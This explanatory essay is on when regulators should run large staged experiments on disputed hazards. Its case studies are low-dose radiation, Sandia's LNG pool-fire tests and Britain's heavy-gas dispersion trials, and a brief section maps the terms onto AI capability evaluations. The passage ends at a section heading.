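# Testing before limits: when regulators should run large staged experiments on hazards that experts dispute

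## Contested hazards, thresholds and the order of testing

A contested hazard is a possible source of harm whose size or existence qualified experts dispute. Low doses of radiation are a long-standing example. Regulators control such hazards through licences, limits or bans, and often have to act well before the experts agree. The American physicist Alvin Weinberg called this the regulator's dilemma. In *Science and Its Limits* (1986), he wrote that researchers could trace smog in Los Angeles to hydrocarbons, which led to a remedy. But the law still requires regulators to set a rule for radiation at a tenth of the natural background level, with very little scientific help in determining how much cancer it causes.

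A regulator in this position has roughly three options. It can set a limit immediately, on the evidence it has, and accept that the limit may turn out far too strict or far too loose. It can pay for experiments first and write the rule afterwards. Or it can set an interim limit that applies during testing and that it means to revise.

The legal scholar Matthew Wansley, in *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016), defended testing under an interim limit. To make a permanent rule, American agencies must answer public comments, weigh costs against benefits and survive review in court. With a new technology they usually lack the facts to do any of this, so they postpone. The industry grows and organises, and by the time the evidence supports a rule, the industry can block it. Wansley would therefore let an agency impose a temporary moratorium or a milder restriction once it shows that a serious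 harm is plausible. A harm is plausible in this sense if it is consistent with existing evidence, even if no study has yet found it. The agency would then run randomised experiments, after which it would have to start making a permanent rule or lift the restriction.

Wansley bases his case on fracking and e-cigarettes, with weaker support from self-driving cars, and concedes that he cannot prove the general claim in the abstract. He leaves out harms that take decades to appear, and he doubts that randomised experiments are feasible or ethical for catastrophic risks. His doubt about catastrophic risks excludes a lot, but it concerns trials that expose people at random, which differ from experiments such as burning a measured quantity of fuel on an empty range.

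### Some terms

- A *hazard* is a source of possible harm. A wet kitchen floor is a hazard whether or not anybody walks on it.
- *Risk* combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. The same wet floor is a small risk in a student flat and a bigger one in a care home.
- A *threshold* is a fixed value or condition that triggers a duty, a restriction or a ban once something reaches it. The legal blood-alcohol limit for drivers is one.
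- A *large-scale test* is an experiment at or near the size of the real event, or one with enough repetitions to measure a rare outcome. Emptying a full office block in a fire drill is a large-scale test of the stairs; timing one person on the way down is not.
- *Staged testing* is a series of tests of growing size or realism, with a decision after each on whether and how to go on. Learner drivers go through it: the car park, then quiet streets, then the motorway, if the instructor agrees.

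### Why qualified people disagree

Experts disagree about a hazard because they lack data at the relevant scale, interpret the same data with different models, or differ on how much risk is acceptable. Disputes about radiation have arisen for each of these reasons.

Nobody seriously disputes that high doses of radiation cause cancer, but there is little reliable data on low doses. About 40 per cent of people in the United States develop cancer at some point anyway, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), in which David Brenner of Columbia University explained that researchers are looking for a very small increase on top of that very large background. In 1980 a committee of the US National Research Council admitted that it did not know whether around 100 millirads a year (a millirad is a small unit of absorbed radiation)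 harmed people at all. Philip Handler, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, made the general point in a letter quoted in *Science and Its Limits*: "the sparser and less reliable the data base, the more opportunity for disagreement."

Where data are scarce, experts rely on models, and two models that fit the same measurements can give different predictions outside the measured range. The standard model for radiation is the linear no-threshold model. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), it holds that harm is directly proportional to dose and that no dose is safe. But Weinberg (1972), in *Science and trans-science*, mentioned indirect evidence that the curve for X-rays is quadratic at low doses, so that harm falls with the square of the dose. Suppose both models are fitted to a finding that a dose of 100 units causes 10 extra cancers per thousand people. At a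 dose of 1 unit, the linear model predicts 0.1 extra cancers per thousand and the quadratic model predicts 0.001, a hundredfold difference.

Advisory bodies have mostly kept the linear model because they have not found strong enough evidence for an alternative. *The LNT Debate in Radiation Protection* (Mossman, 2014) reports that the US National Council on Radiation Protection chose it in 2001 because the data did not overwhelmingly support any other model. The president had ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to consider fixed limits below which radiation would count as safe. In July 2026 the NRC concluded that the evidence does not currently support such limits for cancer and similar effects, according to *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (Mondaq, 2026).

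Yet the commission proposed to change the rules. It would keep the existing dose limits but drop the duty to keep exposure below them "as low as reasonably achievable" (NRC, 2026). Its chairman, Ho Nieh, compared that duty to telling drivers on a road with a limit of 55 miles an hour to go as slowly as they reasonably can. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, told Texas Public Radio that without the duty companies would lose an incentive to maintain protective practices. Whether exposures would rise is a factual question. How much a company should spend to avoid a dose of unproven harm is a question of values, and so is the size of a safety margin. Weinberg suggested in 1986 that a committee of scientists could agree on a dose below which nobody can demonstrate an effect, and that a regulator might then set the limit at a tenth of it. He added that the factor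 of ten was traditional and had no scientific basis.

How much an experiment helps depends on the type of dispute. Experiments can settle a dispute caused by missing data, if someone can fund them at the relevant scale. They can narrow a dispute between models, because new measurements rule out curves that don't fit them, though more than one curve may still fit. They don't resolve disputes about acceptable risk, as Wansley acknowledges of his own proposal. Real controversies combine all three types, and a regulator who orders a test to end a disagreement about values will still face that disagreement after getting a good measurement.

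### Why size matters

Some effects change with scale. Doubling every dimension of a joint of meat multiplies its surface area by four but its volume by eight, so heat has further to travel and less surface per kilogram through which to enter. A cook who simply multiplied the roasting time for a small joint would therefore get the time wrong. Engineers have the same problem with fires, gas clouds and reactors. Scaling up means using a model to predict a full-size event from smaller experiments, and it works only as well as the model captures what changes with size. Weinberg noted in 1972 that engineers avoid this problem with a jet engine by building a full-scale prototype and fixing what goes wrong. A prototype is out of the question for the Aswan Dam or a large power reactor, and because such structures may last a century, it would make little sense to wait for a prototype's weaknesses to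 appear.

Rare events raise a different difficulty, because it takes many trials to show that they are rare. If an accident has probability *p* in each trial, the chance of *n* trials without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*pn*). This chance drops to 5 per cent when *pn* is about 3, so a tester needs about 3,000 trials without an accident to say with 95 per cent confidence that its probability is below one in a thousand.

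Weinberg's figures for nuclear reactors follow this arithmetic. By the mid-1980s the world's light-water reactors, the most common type, had run for some 1,500 reactor-years without a core melt since the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. If the true rate were one melt per 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing no melt in that time would be 22 per cent, so *Science and Its Limits* rules out that rate with only 78 per cent confidence. To rule out a rate of one in 3,000 with 95 per cent confidence, 500 reactors would have to run without a melt until 2000.

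The alternative is to calculate the probability from the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. Norman Rasmussen's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 did this and put the median estimate for a core melt at one in 20,000 reactor-years. The melt at Three Mile Island came after about 700. If Rasmussen's median was correct, the chance of a melt that early was between 3 and 4 per cent. Weinberg thought that differences between that plant and the ones Rasmussen had studied explained most of the discrepancy. That may well be right, but it also illustrates his older complaint that nobody can prove the list of possible failures in such a calculation is complete.

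### Eight billion mice

Weinberg's 1972 paper gives the best-known example of a test too large to run. Standard-setting bodies at the time accepted a yearly dose of about 170 millirem for groups of people (a millirem is a thousandth of a rem, a unit of radiation dose), which Weinberg rounded to 150. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays, roughly 30 rem, doubled the natural mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to dose, 150 millirem, which is one two-hundredth of that amount, should raise the mutation rate by half of one per cent. Detecting so small a rise directly at 95 per cent confidence would take about 8 billion mice. Even at 60 per cent confidence, which few people would want to base a rule on, it would take 195 million.

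The number is so large because the number of animals required grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many animals. Raising the dose about thirtyfold, to 5 rem, should therefore cut the requirement by a factor of about 900, to some 9 million mice, which is close to Weinberg's own figure of about 10 million. Researchers would still have to extrapolate from mice to people. Weinberg also pointed out that no finite experiment can prove that something is totally harmless. Even if the 8 billion mice had shown no effect, the result would have established only a certain probability that there is none.

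Weinberg called such questions trans-scientific, meaning that they are questions of fact that can be stated in the language of science but that science cannot answer. He used the word rather broadly, to cover questions that are too expensive to answer, like the one about the mice, predictions about subjects that are too variable to predict (such as what one head of government will do in a crisis), and choices that rest on values. He advised answering whatever research can answer at reasonable speed and cost, and taking the rest to public hearings and politics. He thought scientists had a particular duty to say where the science stops, and complained that neither side had been quite willing to do that in the bitter dispute over low-level radiation then going on in America.

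He also described a way around the problem. Reactor builders had cut emissions to a hundredth or less of the original standard, and the authorities were lowering the standard to match, which left much less to argue about.

An early letter to *Minerva*, printed under the same title as Weinberg's paper, *Science and Trans-Science*, called his distinction useful but objected that he had mixed questions science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. The difference matters to a regulator because an interim limit and a programme of tests make sense when the obstacle is the present state of knowledge, but no test can settle a difference of values. Most questions about physical hazards can be answered with enough resources. Weinberg himself considered the dispute at the time over emergency cooling in reactors answerable.

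### What testing first costs

Large staged experiments take money and time, the tests themselves can be dangerous, and harm or lost benefits build up until regulators set a final rule.

Expense is the most visible drawback of testing, but not always the largest. Going without the data also costs money. An engineer who is unsure how an alloy behaves makes the part thicker, and Weinberg observed that avoiding such costly overdesign is an important reason to collect the data.

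Time is harder to save, because good scientific practice discourages relying on a single experiment. Wansley accepts that waiting for others to replicate a result would undo much of the benefit of a temporary rule, and settles for one large, careful trial, with an extension if the result is inconclusive. This compromise is reasonable for a product that an agency can recall, but less so when the effects of a wrong answer would be permanent.

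The test itself can also cause harm. People in a trial of a risky product are exposed to its risks, and the usual protections are informed consent and a readiness to stop early once the evidence is clear enough, but people living near an outdoor experiment may not have consented to it.

The harm caused by delay depends on the rule in force during the test. If the activity continues without limits, people may be hurt, and the industry may become too powerful to restrain. If the regulator has banned it, the public loses any benefits it would have brought, which for a safety device could include saved lives. An interim limit leaves some of both problems. Whether a test is worth its drawbacks, including delay, depends above all on how likely its result is to change the rule.

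### The same terms applied to AI

For AI models, the counterpart of a hazard test is the capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, in this case on tasks that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a weapon. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. Testers often want to measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with the other tools they already have. As with reactors, the number of test runs matters. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task once in a thousand attempts has about a 99% chance of failing all ten runs of a ten-run test. Results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability, for example with better tools or prompts. If elicitation is poor, a low score may reflect the testers' effort more than the model's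 ability.

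## Liquefied gas tankers: fire tests ordered after experts disagreed

Natural gas turns to liquid at about −162 °C and shrinks to roughly one six-hundredth of its volume, so ships can carry it across oceans. Liquefied natural gas (LNG) is mostly methane, and a typical tanker holds it in four to six heavily insulated tanks inside a double hull. Tankers had delivered more than 40,000 cargoes since 1959 without one spill from a ruptured cargo tank, according to *Maritime Security* (2007), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. The attacks of 11 September 2001 raised the possibility that somebody might deliberately blow a hole in a tanker near a city, a risk that this record did not cover. By October 2006 energy companies had applied to build 32 new import terminals in the United States and regulators had approved 13 of them,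 but nobody had data on a fire as large as such an attack could cause.

### How a spill burns

LNG must vaporise before it can burn. When spilled on water, it spreads into a pool, boils, and gives off a cold, low-lying cloud that can burn only where methane makes up 5 to 15 per cent of the air. If the cloud meets a spark, the flame travels back to the pool and burns there until almost all the liquid is gone. This is called a pool fire, and a large one is very hard to put out.

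The heat can injure people a long way from the flames. The distance depends on the flame's width, height and surface emissive power, which is the heat that each square metre of flame surface gives off. LNG fires usually give off more than 200 kilowatts per square metre (kW/m²), while a very smoky oil fire may give off only 20 because the smoke absorbs much of the heat. Heat reaching bare skin at 5 kW/m² causes second-degree burns in about 30 seconds. LNG studies use that level to set the hazard distance, the distance from a fire within which people could be seriously hurt.

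As a pool fire widens, it becomes more turbulent and radiates more strongly. Beyond a certain width, too little air reaches the middle, so the fire makes more soot and smoke begins to hide the flame. In other fuels, surface emissive power therefore rises with diameter, peaks and then falls. Researchers expected LNG to follow the same pattern but did not know at what diameter it would peak. Experiments in the 1970s and 1980s had stopped at pools 35 m across, and an attack on a tanker could release up to 100 times as much liquid as those experiments had used. Larger experiments looked too expensive, so researchers relied on models.

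### Six studies and nineteen experts

GAO compared six unclassified studies by the consultancies Quest and ABS, by Sandia National Laboratories (a US government laboratory), by James Fay of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, by William Lehr and Debra Simecek-Beatty, and by Robin Pitblado and colleagues.

| Study | Hole (m²) | Liquid spilled (m³) | Pool diameter (m) | Hazard distance (m) |
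|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quest | 19.6 | 12,500 | 110–156 | 493–531 |
| Sandia | 2–12 | 12,500–37,500 | 209–572 | 784–2,118 |
| Pitblado and colleagues | 1.77 | 17,250 | 171 | 750 |
| ABS | 0.79–19.6 | 12,500 | 200–620 | 650–1,500 |
| Fay | 20 | 14,300 | not available | 1,900 |
| Lehr and Simecek-Beatty | not available | 500 | not available | 500 |

Some of the estimates differ simply because their inputs did. Lehr and Simecek-Beatty, for instance, assumed a spill one twenty-fifth the size of most of the others. But Quest and ABS both modelled 12,500 m³ escaping through a 19.6 m² hole in almost the same wind, and their hazard distances still differed by a factor of three. Quest, which was studying Boston Harbor, assumed that waves would hold the liquid back, and got a pool 110 m across and a hazard distance of 493 m. ABS left waves out and got a semicircular pool 620 m across and a distance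 of 1,500 m. ABS objected that Quest had modelled waves that stand still, whereas moving waves might help to spread the liquid.

In the ABS study, the liquid from the large hole burned off in 4.2 minutes, while the fire from a 0.79 m² hole lasted 51 minutes. A large hole therefore causes a wide, brief fire that can burn people further away, and a small one causes a narrower fire that has more time to damage the ship.

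Sandia looked at several kinds of attack and concluded in 2004 that 1,600 m was a good rule of thumb, although some of its scenarios gave shorter distances and others longer ones. The Coast Guard was already relying on the study to judge whether waterways were suitable for tankers, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves onshore terminals, was using it to assess proposals. The figure therefore worked much like an interim limit, although it was a planning guide with no legal force of its own and nobody had formally labelled it provisional.

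GAO then questioned 19 specialists separately, in three rounds of online questionnaires, so that no strong personality could sway the rest. Of the 15 who gave a view on Sandia's distance, seven thought it about right, four thought it too cautious and four thought it not cautious enough. The panel included at least one author of every study, so some members were judging their own study or a competing one.

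The vote count alone gives no reason to move the figure in either direction, but the experts' reasons are more informative. Most of those who found 1,600 m too cautious objected to how Sandia had modelled the fire. They argued either that it had overestimated the surface emissive power of very large fires or that it had used the pool's maximum size, although a pool starts to shrink once it ignites. Those who wanted a longer distance were worried about the ship, particularly cascading failure, in which the cold liquid and the fire from one broken tank cause other tanks to fail. Because the two groups were largely concerned with different things, it would take different experiments to answer them.

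Sandia had assumed that a cascade would involve no more than three of a ship's five tanks. Nine of 15 experts agreed, but five complained that Sandia had not explained how it reached that number, and three thought a ship could lose every tank. More experts, 12 of 16, accepted that a cascade would probably not enlarge the fire or its hazard distance by more than 20 to 30 per cent.

### From the ranking to the instruction

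GAO also asked the panel to rank 19 subjects for research. The behaviour of large fires came first, cascading failure second, large spills on water third and large fire tests fourth. The US Department of Energy had already funded a Sandia study that covered all of these four except cascading failure. The experts suggested test fires between 15 m and 1,000 m across, with a median of 100 m, the largest size Sandia planned. GAO recommended that the department add the missing subjects, above all cascading failure.

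In a report on the 2008 budget, which the Department of Energy's *Liquefied Natural Gas Safety Research* (2012) reproduces, a House committee turned the recommendation into an instruction, directing the department to add seven subjects to its study. These were the seven from the panel's top ten that the existing study left out. One of them, "risk tolerability assessments", concerns how much risk people should accept, which no fire test could settle.

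Sandia had been planning the fire tests since the second half of 2006, after the conflicting studies had caused public concern. The panel therefore did not start the tests, but it extended the programme to cover the ship as well as the fire.

### Two fires in a pond

*The Phoenix Series Large Scale LNG Pool Fire Experiments* (Blanchat, Helmick and colleagues, 2011) describes how Sandia built a cheaper test site at Albuquerque, New Mexico, because a conventional facility would have cost too much. Engineers dug a shallow pond 120 m across and used the soil to build a reservoir for 310,000 US gallons (about 1,170 m³), with an insulated liner and cover. Ordinary concrete pipes ran from the bottom of the reservoir to the middle of the pond. When a crew lifted a plug, the liquefied gas flowed through the pipes by gravity, so Sandia did not need expensive cryogenic pumps.

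The fuel was almost pure methane. This made the data easier to interpret and reduced the risk of the small explosions that can occur when very cold liquid meets water. Heat sensors, spectrometers and cameras stood around the pond, and Air Force helicopters filmed from above. Everyone had to stay at least 900 m away because calculations showed that, if the vapour did not ignite at once, a flammable cloud could drift 700 m. If the cloud then caught fire, its heat could injure people 200 m further on.

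Sandia planned a staged series of fire tests with pools about 35, 70 and 100 m wide. The first would repeat the largest size from earlier experiments to check the old data before the team tested larger pools. On 19 February 2009 the team aimed for a fire about 33 m wide, but the liquid left the reservoir at less than a third of the planned rate and the pool grew to only 21 m. The surface emissive power, averaged over the whole flame, was 277 ± 60 kW/m².

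The team then modified the reservoir, adding a ceiling, a ring of nozzles to spray liquid nitrogen, and an ice shield on the floor. On 10 December 2009 it released about 52,500 gallons (199 m³) through three pipes in less than two and a half minutes. The pool spread to 83 m and the flames averaged 146 m high. Surface emissive power was 286 ± 20 kW/m², a narrower margin than in the earlier test. Some instruments on the south side gave lower readings, probably because smoke from burning grass had drifted in front of them.

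In an earlier test, Sandia had measured 190 kW/m² from a pool 10 m across. The rise from 190 to 277 and then 286 suggests that radiation levels off near 100 m. Some experts had expected large fires to radiate less than the 220 kW/m² Sandia assumed in the 2004 study, but at this size the measured value was 30 per cent higher, and there was hardly any smoke around either flame. Those experts may still be right about much larger fires, which Sandia also expects to produce more smoke.

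The second fire was unexpectedly narrow, at only 56 m across on a pool of 83 m. If both were circular, the flames covered less than half of the liquid. Earlier analyses had assumed that fire and pool were the same size, because they were in earlier experiments. But those experiments had burned still liquid in pans, whose rims help hold the flame in place, and open water has no rim. Blanchat and colleagues suggested several other causes, including air rushing in towards a big fire and pushing against the spreading flame, and water condensing in the cold layer above the pool. They also saw flames settle on objects that stuck out of the fire. In a real spill the ship would be such an object, so a fire that is smaller than expected might also stay closer to the hull.

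Sandia used a 3 m gas burner indoors, the largest used for this purpose until then, to predict the height of much wider fires. The results suggest that a fire 200 m across would be about 1.5 times as tall as it is wide, and a fire 400 m across about 1.1 times. Many earlier studies had used a ratio of 1.5 for fires of every size. The Department of Energy reported that both outdoor fires closely matched the burner results, which gives some support for extrapolating from 3 m to several hundred.

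### The missing third fire and the missing total

Sandia attempted three tests and completed two, probably in large part because of the reservoir. For the December test, the team had calculated the effects of a 300,000-gallon spill, nearly six times what it released. When Sandia priced a later series in 2014, it proposed steel tanks to avoid the old reservoir's high rate of boil-off. Blanchat and colleagues wrote that the two successful fires gave enough data to develop models for pools of 200 to 400 m. That may be true, but Sandia had an obvious motive to find two tests sufficient after failing to complete the third. The models have to extrapolate to between two and five times the diameter of the larger pool. The only burn rate (the speed at which fire consumes the liquid) from the two spills comes from the 21 m pool, because the reservoir ran dry in the second test before the pool reached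 a steady size.

In its discussion of costs, Sandia names the Department of Energy and the Coast Guard as funders and gives a schedule, but no total cost. It describes the design as simple and low-cost, which it attributes to the rig not having to meet the standards of a working LNG plant. The team compensated with a long series of hazard analyses, reviews and permits.

### What the spill does to the ship

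The second half of the programme dealt with cascading failure, and its results for whole ships come from computer models rather than from holing a loaded tanker. The models had four to five million elements each, and Sandia ran one detailed damage analysis for each of the two main tanker designs. In physical tests, Sandia measured the strength of two grades of ship steel between −161 and 800 °C, and chilled steel plates and welded hull structures with liquid nitrogen to see how they cracked. It also exposed four types of tank insulation to the heat of a large LNG fire for at least 40 minutes, and all four survived.

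In these models, up to 40 per cent of the liquid spilled from a tank stays inside the ship, where its cold makes the steel brittle and cracks it. The fire then softens steel that the cold did not damage. After a medium or large breach, the ship would be disabled and at risk of sinking, so the burn distance alone understates the harm to the vessel and the harbour.

The Department of Energy judged it extremely unlikely that several tanks would fail at once, because most of the serious damage comes 15 to 30 minutes after the breach, when the fire from a large spill is already dying down. Tanks might fail one after another, which would make the fire last longer but not reach further towards people on shore. The risk is higher in membrane tankers, whose tanks depend on the inner hull for support. In the membrane tanker model, a corner of the hull next to a neighbouring tank cracked, and the department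 called a breach of that tank possible but not certain.

This answers the experts who thought 1,600 m too short, though the evidence is weaker than what the fires provided on heat. Sandia compared its model with one of its test structures and found that the cracks were similar in direction and extent, but a welded test piece is very different from a 330 m ship. The department noted that the model placed most of the membrane ship's cracks along the edge of the chilled area, probably because of how the calculation worked, and that real cracks would spread through much of that area. Weinberg's complaint that nobody can prove a reactor study's list of ways to fail is complete applies here too.

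### A correction of a few per cent

In 2012 the department told Congress that hazard distances to the public would shrink by "at least two to seven percent" compared with earlier studies. The change is small because two larger corrections nearly cancel out. The measured surface emissive power was 30 per cent above the old assumption, which lengthens the distance. Under the new rule for flame height, very wide fires have shorter flames, which reduces the distance. Sandia also replaced a flat 20 per cent allowance for heat absorbed by the air with a formula.

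| Scenario | Hazard distance, 2004 (m) | Hazard distance, new data (m) | Distance at which heat can damage steel, 2004 (m) | The same, new data (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tank, 5 m² hole (standard case) | 1,305 | 1,266 | 391 | 433 |
| One tank, 12 m² hole | 1,920 | 1,748 | 602 | 636 |
| Three tanks, 2 m² holes | 784 | 895 | 250 | 299 |
| Three tanks, 5 m² holes | 2,118 | 1,894 | 630 | 697 |

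The hazard distance shrinks by 39 m, or 3 per cent, in the standard case. With three tanks and small holes, it grows by 14 per cent, presumably because the pool is only about 200 m wide and the new rule for flame height lowers the flames less for a fire of that size. The distance within which heat can damage steel (37.5 kW/m²) increases in all four rows. However, Sandia calculated pool sizes by the same method as before and did not allow for a fire that covers only part of its pool, so the real distances may be shorter.

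The new numbers changed little about how agencies assess sites. The department concluded that planners should keep the 2004 approach, with a one-tank spill as the standard case and a three-tank spill as the maximum. It recommended updated values for the fire models and repeated that each site needs its own analysis. Its more practical advice, based on the ship study, was that ports should put more effort into preventing a large breach, for example by controlling other vessels' movements and enforcing exclusion zones, and plan for a crippled tanker that cannot move to a safe anchorage.

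This may not have been worth several years of work. Two of GAO's experts had pointed out that 1,600 m is not an exact boundary between danger and safety. To a planner who agrees, a difference of 39 m does not matter.

Nobody knew before the tests that the correction would be so small. In 2004 Sandia used surface emissive powers from 175 to 350 kW/m², which gave hazard distances from 1,156 to 1,652 m in the standard case. After the fires it used 248 to 326 kW/m², which gives 1,183 to 1,347 m. The spread due to this one input fell from about 500 m to about 160 m. Some experts had also suspected that a very large fire would break up into several shorter flames, and Sandia had noted that this could cut hazard distances by a factor of two or three. In that case the true distance might have been nearer 500 m, and ports would have been paying for unnecessary precautions. In the tests, a flame 146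 m high on a base 56 m wide did not look like a cluster of short ones, although a fire several times wider might still break up.

This is a good defence of the fire tests as far as heat is concerned, but a weaker defence of the programme's priorities. The widest gap between comparable studies, Quest and ABS, came from the size of the pool, which depended mainly on how each study treated waves. Sandia, however, burned its methane on a sheltered pond. The panel had ranked wind, weather and waves only tenth, and seven years after its report nobody had run a realistic experiment on how waves affect a spill.

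### The price of a larger fire

GAO had written about import terminals, but when the French energy company GDF Suez approached Sandia in September 2013, it was also concerned with export plants, road and rail accidents and fuel depots, where LNG would spill on land. It wanted an estimate for the largest LNG tests ever conducted, and planned to organise a consortium of energy companies to help pay for them.

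Blanchat, Brady and colleagues (2014), in *Cost Estimate for a Proposed GDF Suez LNG Testing Program*, priced 20 tests, half of them on land and half on water. Ten would be fires, and the other ten would release gas clouds without igniting them. After some small trials of the equipment, the series would go up in three stages:

- eight spills of 70 m³
- eight spills of 200 m³, about the size of Sandia's second fire
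- four spills of 1,500 m³, more than seven times that size

The net cost was about 20 million dollars, after subtracting some 6 million for equipment that GDF Suez could keep and reuse. Sandia gave a range of −30 to +50 per cent, which is 14 to 30 million dollars when applied to the net cost.

In the cost breakdown, the fuel, about 2.4 million gallons in some 240 lorry loads, accounts for a little over 3 million dollars. Eight steel tanks to replace the leaky arrangement of 2009 would cost 5 million. Masts and sensors to track the gas clouds add nearly 3 million, and preparing and running a remote site adds another 3 million. A remote site was needed because the largest clouds required about 2 km of clearance, and the nearest inhabited building was less than 1.5 km from the pond. Most of the remainder pays for staff and overheads. Because a whole series of tests can share much of the equipment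 and the site, dropping the largest stage would reduce the total cost by a smaller proportion than it would reduce fuel use.

Sandia presented the estimate as a basis for informal discussion, without making a commitment. If GDF Suez had accepted, planning would have taken most of 2014, and the tests and analysis would have run until 2017. The largest spill would still have been about an eighth of the 12,500 m³ that most studies in GAO's review had assumed for a single tank.

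GDF Suez also asked about waves. Sandia proposed pouring liquid nitrogen, which does not burn, into a test basin with a wave machine. The equipment alone would cost about $5 million, nearly all of it for the machine, because researchers need waves they can repeat exactly and cannot get these in the open sea. Blanchat and colleagues thought this was a lot of money for a first look at the problem and suggested that a series of smaller tests might be better.

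## Heavy gas clouds: trials shared between a regulator and industry

Ten of the 20 tests that Sandia priced for GDF Suez would have released gas without igniting it. Unburnt gas is a different hazard from a pool fire, and some gases, such as chlorine, poison people without burning. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at workplaces and large chemical sites, began releasing heavy gas in the open air in 1976. *The HSE Programme of Research and Model Development on Heavy Gas Dispersion*, written by two HSE officials, Barrell and McQuaid, about ten years after the work started, describes the trials. HSE alone paid for the first ones, and 38 other organisations then helped to pay for trials with clouds 50 times as large.

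### Why a heavy cloud stays low

The usual formulas for air pollution are for chimney smoke, which is about as dense as the surrounding air or lighter. Many gases that industry stores are denser, either because their molecules are heavy, as with chlorine, or because they are very cold, as with the vapour from LNG. If a tank fails, such a gas collapses under its own weight and spreads along the ground in every direction, even some distance upwind, and it runs downhill. *Workbook on the Dispersion of Dense Gases* (Britter and McQuaid, 1988) describes an accident at Crarae in Scotland in 1886, when fumes from a large gunpowder blast flowed down the floor of a quarry into the cutting of its approach road and killed seven people.

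Density has two opposite effects on how far the danger reaches. If an eddy lifts a pocket of heavy gas into the lighter air above, the pocket sinks back, so little fresh air mixes in and the gas stays concentrated for longer. But density also makes the cloud spread wide and flat, which gives air a larger surface to enter through. The distance a model predicts depends on the balance between these effects, and a modest error in either can change it considerably.

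The simplest models treat the cloud as a cylinder with the same concentration throughout. Its edge moves outwards at a speed proportional to √(g′h), where h is the cloud's height and g′ is gravity multiplied by the gas's excess density as a fraction of the density of air. If the gas is as warm as the air, mixing increases the cloud's volume by the same factor that it reduces the excess density. g′h is then inversely proportional to the square of the radius, so the edge slows down as the cloud widens, and the radius grows with the square root of time. Laboratory experiments confirmed this. The calculated radius doesn't depend on how much air has mixed in, but the concentration does, and modellers in the 1970s had to assume a mixing rate with hardly any large-scale data to check it against.

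They also disagreed about how much of a tank's contents would enter the cloud. When a tank of gas liquefied under pressure bursts, part of the liquid flashes into vapour at once and some of the rest flies up as spray. One common rule set the amount of spray equal to the amount of vapour, and another set it at twice as much. HSE's second report on Canvey Island, published in 1981, assumed that all the liquid entered the cloud. If a fifth of a tank's contents flashes, the cloud starts with 40, 60 or 100 per cent of the contents, depending on the rule.

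### Canvey Island could not wait

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had to judge the danger from oil and gas installations close to people's homes on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. A government advisory committee on major hazards had also asked it for research on large releases of heavy gas. HSE would use the results to advise on where hazardous plants should go, check operators' safety reports, and work out what had happened after an accident.

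Barrell and McQuaid give the aims as better data, less uncertainty in the estimates and, as far as possible, consensus among the people who use them. Consensus is an unusual aim for a research programme, but it makes sense for a regulator. If HSE and a company calculate different distances for the same tank, they will argue about the models and may never discuss the tank itself.

For immediate decisions, HSE relied on provisional models built from existing knowledge, much as another regulator might use an interim limit. The Safety and Reliability Directorate of the UK Atomic Energy Authority wrote a computer program called DENZ for gas that escapes all at once, and later one called CRUNCH for steady leaks. Some inputs were weak. The second Canvey report, for example, estimated how much air an expanding cloud draws in using a rule of thumb based on a few ammonia accidents, evidence that Britter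 and McQuaid call "admittedly somewhat sketchy".

### From 40 cubic metres to 2,000

Between 1976 and 1978 the Chemical Defence Establishment at Porton Down released 42 clouds of 40 m³ for HSE, in varied weather and on varied ground, and measured how the gas thinned out. Each cloud was a fixed volume at air temperature and pressure, released all at once. This left out boiling liquid and high-pressure jets so that the researchers could study spreading and mixing alone. HSE meant these trials as preparation for larger ones, but the directorate also used the results to revise the mixing rates in DENZ.

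Warren Spring Laboratory then reproduced six of the 42 trials in a wind tunnel at 1/25 scale, with clouds of less than three litres. A small cloud behaves like a large one only if the balance between gravity and wind stays the same. This balance is the Richardson number, g′L/U², where g′ is gravity scaled by the gas's excess density relative to air, L is the size of the cloud and U is the wind speed. With the same gas at 1/25 scale, the wind must drop to a fifth of its speed, which is difficult to produce in a tunnel. The laboratory found that it could use a heavier gas, up to 5.74 times as dense as air, and a faster wind without noticeably changing the cloud.

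Concentrations measured in the tunnel and in the more reliable field trials agreed within a factor of two or three. The tunnel team could also repeat a release many times, which is too expensive to do outdoors. Seven runs in still air differed by about 30 per cent, but in another set-up the highest concentration in 20 supposedly identical runs was almost ten times the lowest. A field reading three times higher than a model predicts may therefore be due to chance, and one full-size trial, however well instrumented, cannot show that a model is right or wrong.

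The large trials took place at Thorney Island in West Sussex from 1982 to 1984. A container 14 m wide and 13 m high held 2,000 m³ of gas. When the crew removed the container, the exposed column of gas collapsed. The team carried out 29 trials and collected up to 100 gas sensor records in each, at distances of up to 750 m. They also filmed the trials and took detailed measurements of wind and turbulence.

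The first trials, on flat, open ground, tested whether findings from small clouds held for large ones, and they did. Existing types of model could describe the results, which were consistent with those from Porton Down and the wind tunnel. Before the trials, the tunnel team had simulated Thorney Island at 1/40 scale using the planned conditions, and its results agreed with the field measurements about as well as before.

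Later trials tested how obstacles affect the gas cloud. Four used a fence 5 m high, two used 10 m screens that imitated a line of trees, and four used a building about 9 m along each side. At the fence, the front of the cloud splashed up to about three times the fence's height, and the fence then held back some or most of the gas. A final group of trials tested steady leaks.

Even these clouds were small compared with what a bad accident could release. Britter and McQuaid mention rail tank cars that carry 80 tonnes. That much chlorine would produce about 27,000 m³ of pure gas, more than 13 times the volume of a Thorney Island cloud.

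HSE changed its model because of the cheap stage of the programme. The large, expensive trials mostly confirmed what was already known, at least on open ground, but HSE needed them before it could trust the wind tunnel, which costs far less and can include the buildings and slopes of a real site. Barrell and McQuaid expected most later experiments to move to tunnels for this reason.

### Who paid, and who could see the data

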